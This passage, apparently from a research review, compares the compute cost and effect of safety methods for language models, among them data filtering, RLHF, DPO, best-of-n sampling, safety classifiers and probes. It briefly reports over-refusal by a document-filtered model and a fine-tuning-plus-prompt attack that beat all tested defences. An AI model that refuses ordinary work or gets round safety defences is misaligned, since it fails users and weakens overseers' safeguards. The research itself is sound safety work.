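Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model kept two thirds of its above-chance performance. Their most accurate classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took too much compute to run on the whole corpus. A much smaller model scored almost as well on synthetic test documents (0.94 against 0.96 on a scale up to 1). Using Claude as a second check on real pre-training text made the filter worse.

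A document filter discards some harmless text and misses some harmful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many of the other documents contained a few medical tokens, which the filter missed.

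They therefore trained a classifier to mark individual tokens, and either hid those tokens from the model or excluded them from the loss. When they hid the tokens, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as one trained on token labels.

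Filtering can increase hallucinations about the removed subject. When asked how adults get botulism, one filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Refusal training helps. After the same refusal training, the model trained without the medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

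### The cost of labels and of changing one's mind

A scorer with M parameters takes 2M FLOP to read a token, and training a model with N parameters on that token takes 6N. If both process the text once, then

scoring / training = 2M / 6N = M / (3N).

The table applies this formula to the scorers above and to larger models.

| Scorer | Scorer parameters | Model parameters | Scoring as a share of training |
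|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | 124 million | 33% |
| The same scorer, larger model | 124 million | 8 billion | 0.5% |
| Maini and colleagues | 7 billion | 1.7 billion | 137% |
| The same scorer, larger model | 7 billion | 70 billion | 3.3% |
| Rathi and Radford | 224 million | 1.8 billion | 4% |

The last figure would be 8% if each of the classifier's two halves, which read the text in opposite directions, has 224 million parameters. Korbak and colleagues argue that scoring takes little compute at scale because the scorer can be much smaller than the model. The second row supports this, since scoring takes only half a percent of the compute for pre-training. But for 15 trillion tokens that is 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP, about 465 times the compute for the PPO run in the earlier 8-billion-parameter example.

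O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% of the training FLOP, but filtering probably took a much larger share of the chip time. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,900 GPU-hours. Training the model on 550 billion tokens would take about 21,000 GPU-hours at the speed of the Olmo 3 run, so filtering used roughly 14% as many. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, which may explain part of the gap between the two percentages.

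In the LessWrong discussion *Pretraining language models with human preferences*, a reader objected that fine-tuning is far easier than tagging a whole corpus and training from scratch. The reply was that developers can reuse the tags in every later run, whereas RLHF requires scoring new answers each time. This is an advantage over preference data because a web page's label doesn't depend on which model is trained on it, while Lambert says developers need to collect preference data on answers from the model they are training.

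The advantage disappears if the developer changes the standard, for example by deciding that the model should treat a new kind of text as harmful. Scoring the corpus again takes another 0.5% of pre-training compute, but the developer must also pre-train the model again. In the 8-billion-parameter example, repeating pre-training takes 90,000 times as much compute as another PPO run.

Starting the intervention late saves some of that compute but loses much of the benefit. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also reports the best results when interventions start at the beginning or after 20% of the run. The same LessWrong reader sensibly suggested testing a standard by fine-tuning first and adding it to pre-training once it has settled.

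### Demonstrations, DPO and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs no reward model or rollouts, but people had to write the example answers for InstructGPT. Supervised fine-tuning can account for much of the improvement that papers attribute to feedback, as it did in the RLHF-V and OPA-DPO experiments.

DPO and PPO took similar amounts of compute in the 8-billion-parameter example, so the choice between them should depend on quality. The most relevant tests compare DPO with GRPO rather than PPO, and their results conflict. In the image experiment by Long and colleagues, DPO improved Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions and GRPO made them worse. In the Meta team's work on long factual answers, DPO and the preferred version of GRPO gave almost the same share of supported claims, but the GRPO model did better when GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the original model's.

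The choice of reward may explain more of the difference in results than the choice of algorithm does. When the Meta team changed only GRPO's reward, the results of GPT-4o's comparisons changed about as much as they did between GRPO and DPO. In the image experiment, the two methods also learned from different labels. A fair test of DPO against PPO on hallucinations would start both methods from the same model and train DPO and PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs.

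### When choosing among answers costs more than training

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. The model generates n answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The extra answers take compute for every prompt, so training the model instead takes less compute overall once it has generated enough text.

Let C be the compute for training and E the extra compute for each token that reaches the user. The break-even point in tokens is

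T = C / E.

With n answers, the model writes n − 1 more than it otherwise would, and a reward model with M parameters reads all n. Therefore

E = 2N(n − 1) + 2Mn.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 16 answers instead of one takes an extra 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP per output token. The PPO run took 8 × 10^18 FLOP, so PPO uses less total compute after about 33 million output tokens, not counting scoring. If the reward model is as large as the language model, scoring adds 2.56 × 10^11 FLOP per token and the break-even point falls to 16 million tokens, or about 32,000 answers of 500 tokens. A popular service could produce that many in minutes. Both methods need a trained reward model, so its training doesn't affect the comparison.

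The next table gives the break-even point for other one-time costs, always against best-of-16 with one equally large reward model.

| One-time cost for an 8-billion-parameter model | FLOP | Break-even in tokens | In 500-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one answer per prompt | 8.0 × 10^18 | 16 million | 32,000 |
| GRPO, eight answers per prompt | 3.8 × 10^19 | 77 million | 155,000 |
| GRPO, a 70-billion-parameter model checks 20 claims per answer | 1.9 × 10^21 | 3.9 billion | 7.7 million |
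| Tagging 15 trillion tokens of pre-training text | 3.7 × 10^21 | 7.5 billion | 15 million |

Best-of-n does even worse in chip time because most of its extra work is generation, which is slow. The earlier PPO timings suggest that generation reaches 7% of peak speed, scoring 23% and the PPO run as a whole 19%. At those speeds, the first break-even point falls from 16 million tokens to about 9 million.

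The third row assumes that best-of-16 uses an ordinary reward model. If it used the same claim checker as the GRPO run, judging would account for most of the compute in both. The GRPO run judges 800,000 answers in total, and best-of-16 judges 16 per prompt, so the two would use equal compute after about 50,000 prompts. A compute-intensive judge therefore makes training more attractive, provided that the model retains what it learns.

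The formula assumes that both methods give equally good answers, which they may not. The *Math-Shepherd* results for Mistral allow a direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues used step-level feedback both to train the model and to choose among its answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| | Before PPO | After PPO with step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 28.6% | 33.0% |
| Best of 256 answers | 37.3% | 41.1% |

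Choosing the best of 256 answers (best-of-256) added 8.7 percentage points and training added 4.4. Together they added 12.5, close to the sum of the two. But best-of-256 would use more compute than the example PPO run after about 2,000 answers of 500 tokens. Sampling is therefore the better use of compute for a few difficult questions, but a public chatbot answers so many that training is better.

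More samples can't make up for a poor judge. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers are free of hallucinations. At least one of 16 independent answers will then be correct 99% of the time. But if the judge approves 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the false ones, only

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 60%

of the approved answers are correct. Drawing more answers makes it likelier that the judge approves at least one, but leaves this 60% unchanged.

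### Checking and correcting answers

Instead of having a model write many answers, a developer can check one. Checking an answer with BAFE costs 6.7 cents at the prices Zhao and colleagues measured. Writing a 500-token answer with an 8-billion-parameter model costs about a hundredth of a cent in A100 time at 10% utilisation, so the check costs more than 600 times as much. The check could still be worthwhile for a medical report, but hardly for casual conversation.

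Simpler checks use less compute. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that reads both the user's request and the model's answer. It more than halved successful attempts to get harmful output, but increased compute by 50%. Anthropic then built a two-stage version, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. If the first stage added 2% to compute and passed on a tenth of the exchanges, and the second added 50% for each of those, the average increase would be 7%.

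A developer can also search for safer text while the model writes. The search algorithm of Maini and colleagues keeps several partial answers, tries several next tokens for each, and discards the half of the candidates most likely to lead to the warning tag. With four partial answers and four next tokens for each, every step takes 16 passes through the model instead of one.

Giving the model better sources may prevent some errors before its output is checked. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a model to answer factual questions with a web browser and cite its sources took about 0.01% of pre-training compute. On one question-answering benchmark, this training helped more than a 13-fold increase in pre-training compute would. They estimate that it adds no compute per use, although processing the web pages a model reads also takes compute.

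Prasad and colleagues used probes for both training and correction, and achieved a 58% relative reduction in hallucinations. Training accounted for only about a sixth of that reduction, and corrections during and after writing accounted for the rest. This experiment is the closest comparison of the two uses of feedback on hallucinations. However, correction takes extra compute for every answer.

### Combining the methods

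Many of these methods address different weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, offered some protection against this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that both trained the model further and put the information in the prompt.

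According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's pre-training text, then trained one model for capability and another for safety, and merged the two through on-policy distillation. The report's account of this work doesn't separate the effect of each stage.

The main gap in the evidence is about hallucinations. The pre-training experiments measured toxicity, private data, dangerous knowledge or compliance with harmful requests, whereas most of the work on fine-grained rewards measured factual errors. None of these studies applied the same judge to the same model before, during and after training. The percentages in the last column below come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

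| Method | One-time compute, share of pre-training | Compute per use | Human labour | Evidence on hallucinations or harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags on pre-training sentences | 33% in the experiment, 0.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model | Almost unchanged | Examples to train the scorer | Toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011 |
| Document filtering | 0.83% in *Deep Ignorance* | Unchanged | Expert-labelled examples | Less dangerous knowledge; no direct test of hallucinations |
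| Token filtering | 4–8% for a 1.8-billion-parameter model | Unchanged | Little, since AI models made the labels | Much less medical knowledge, but false medical answers without refusal training |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.13% for InstructGPT | Unchanged | People write answers | Half of the reduction in answers with errors in the RLHF-V experiment |
| DPO on whole answers | 0.0009% in the example | Unchanged | Preference pairs from people or AI | With AI rankings, LLaVA's hallucination rate fell from 54.5% to 10.5% |
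| PPO on whole answers | 0.0011% in the example, 1.6% for InstructGPT | Unchanged | Preference pairs and often example answers | Made-up content fell from 41% to 21%, including the effect of fine-tuning |
| Fine-grained rewards | 0.005–0.27% in the GRPO example | Unchanged | Error marks, or none with an AI judge | Llama's supported claims rose from 63.9% to 68.6%, or to 64.7% with whole-answer rewards |
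| Best of 16 answers | Training the reward model | 32 times as much | Preference pairs for the reward model | Depends on the judge; best of 256 raised maths accuracy from 28.6% to 37.3% |
| Safety classifier on each exchange | Training the classifier | 50% more, less in two stages | Not reported | More than halved successful attacks |
| Correction with probes | Training the probes | Up to 32 repairs per suspicious claim | Little, since Gemini made the labels | About five sixths of a 58% relative reduction in hallucinations |
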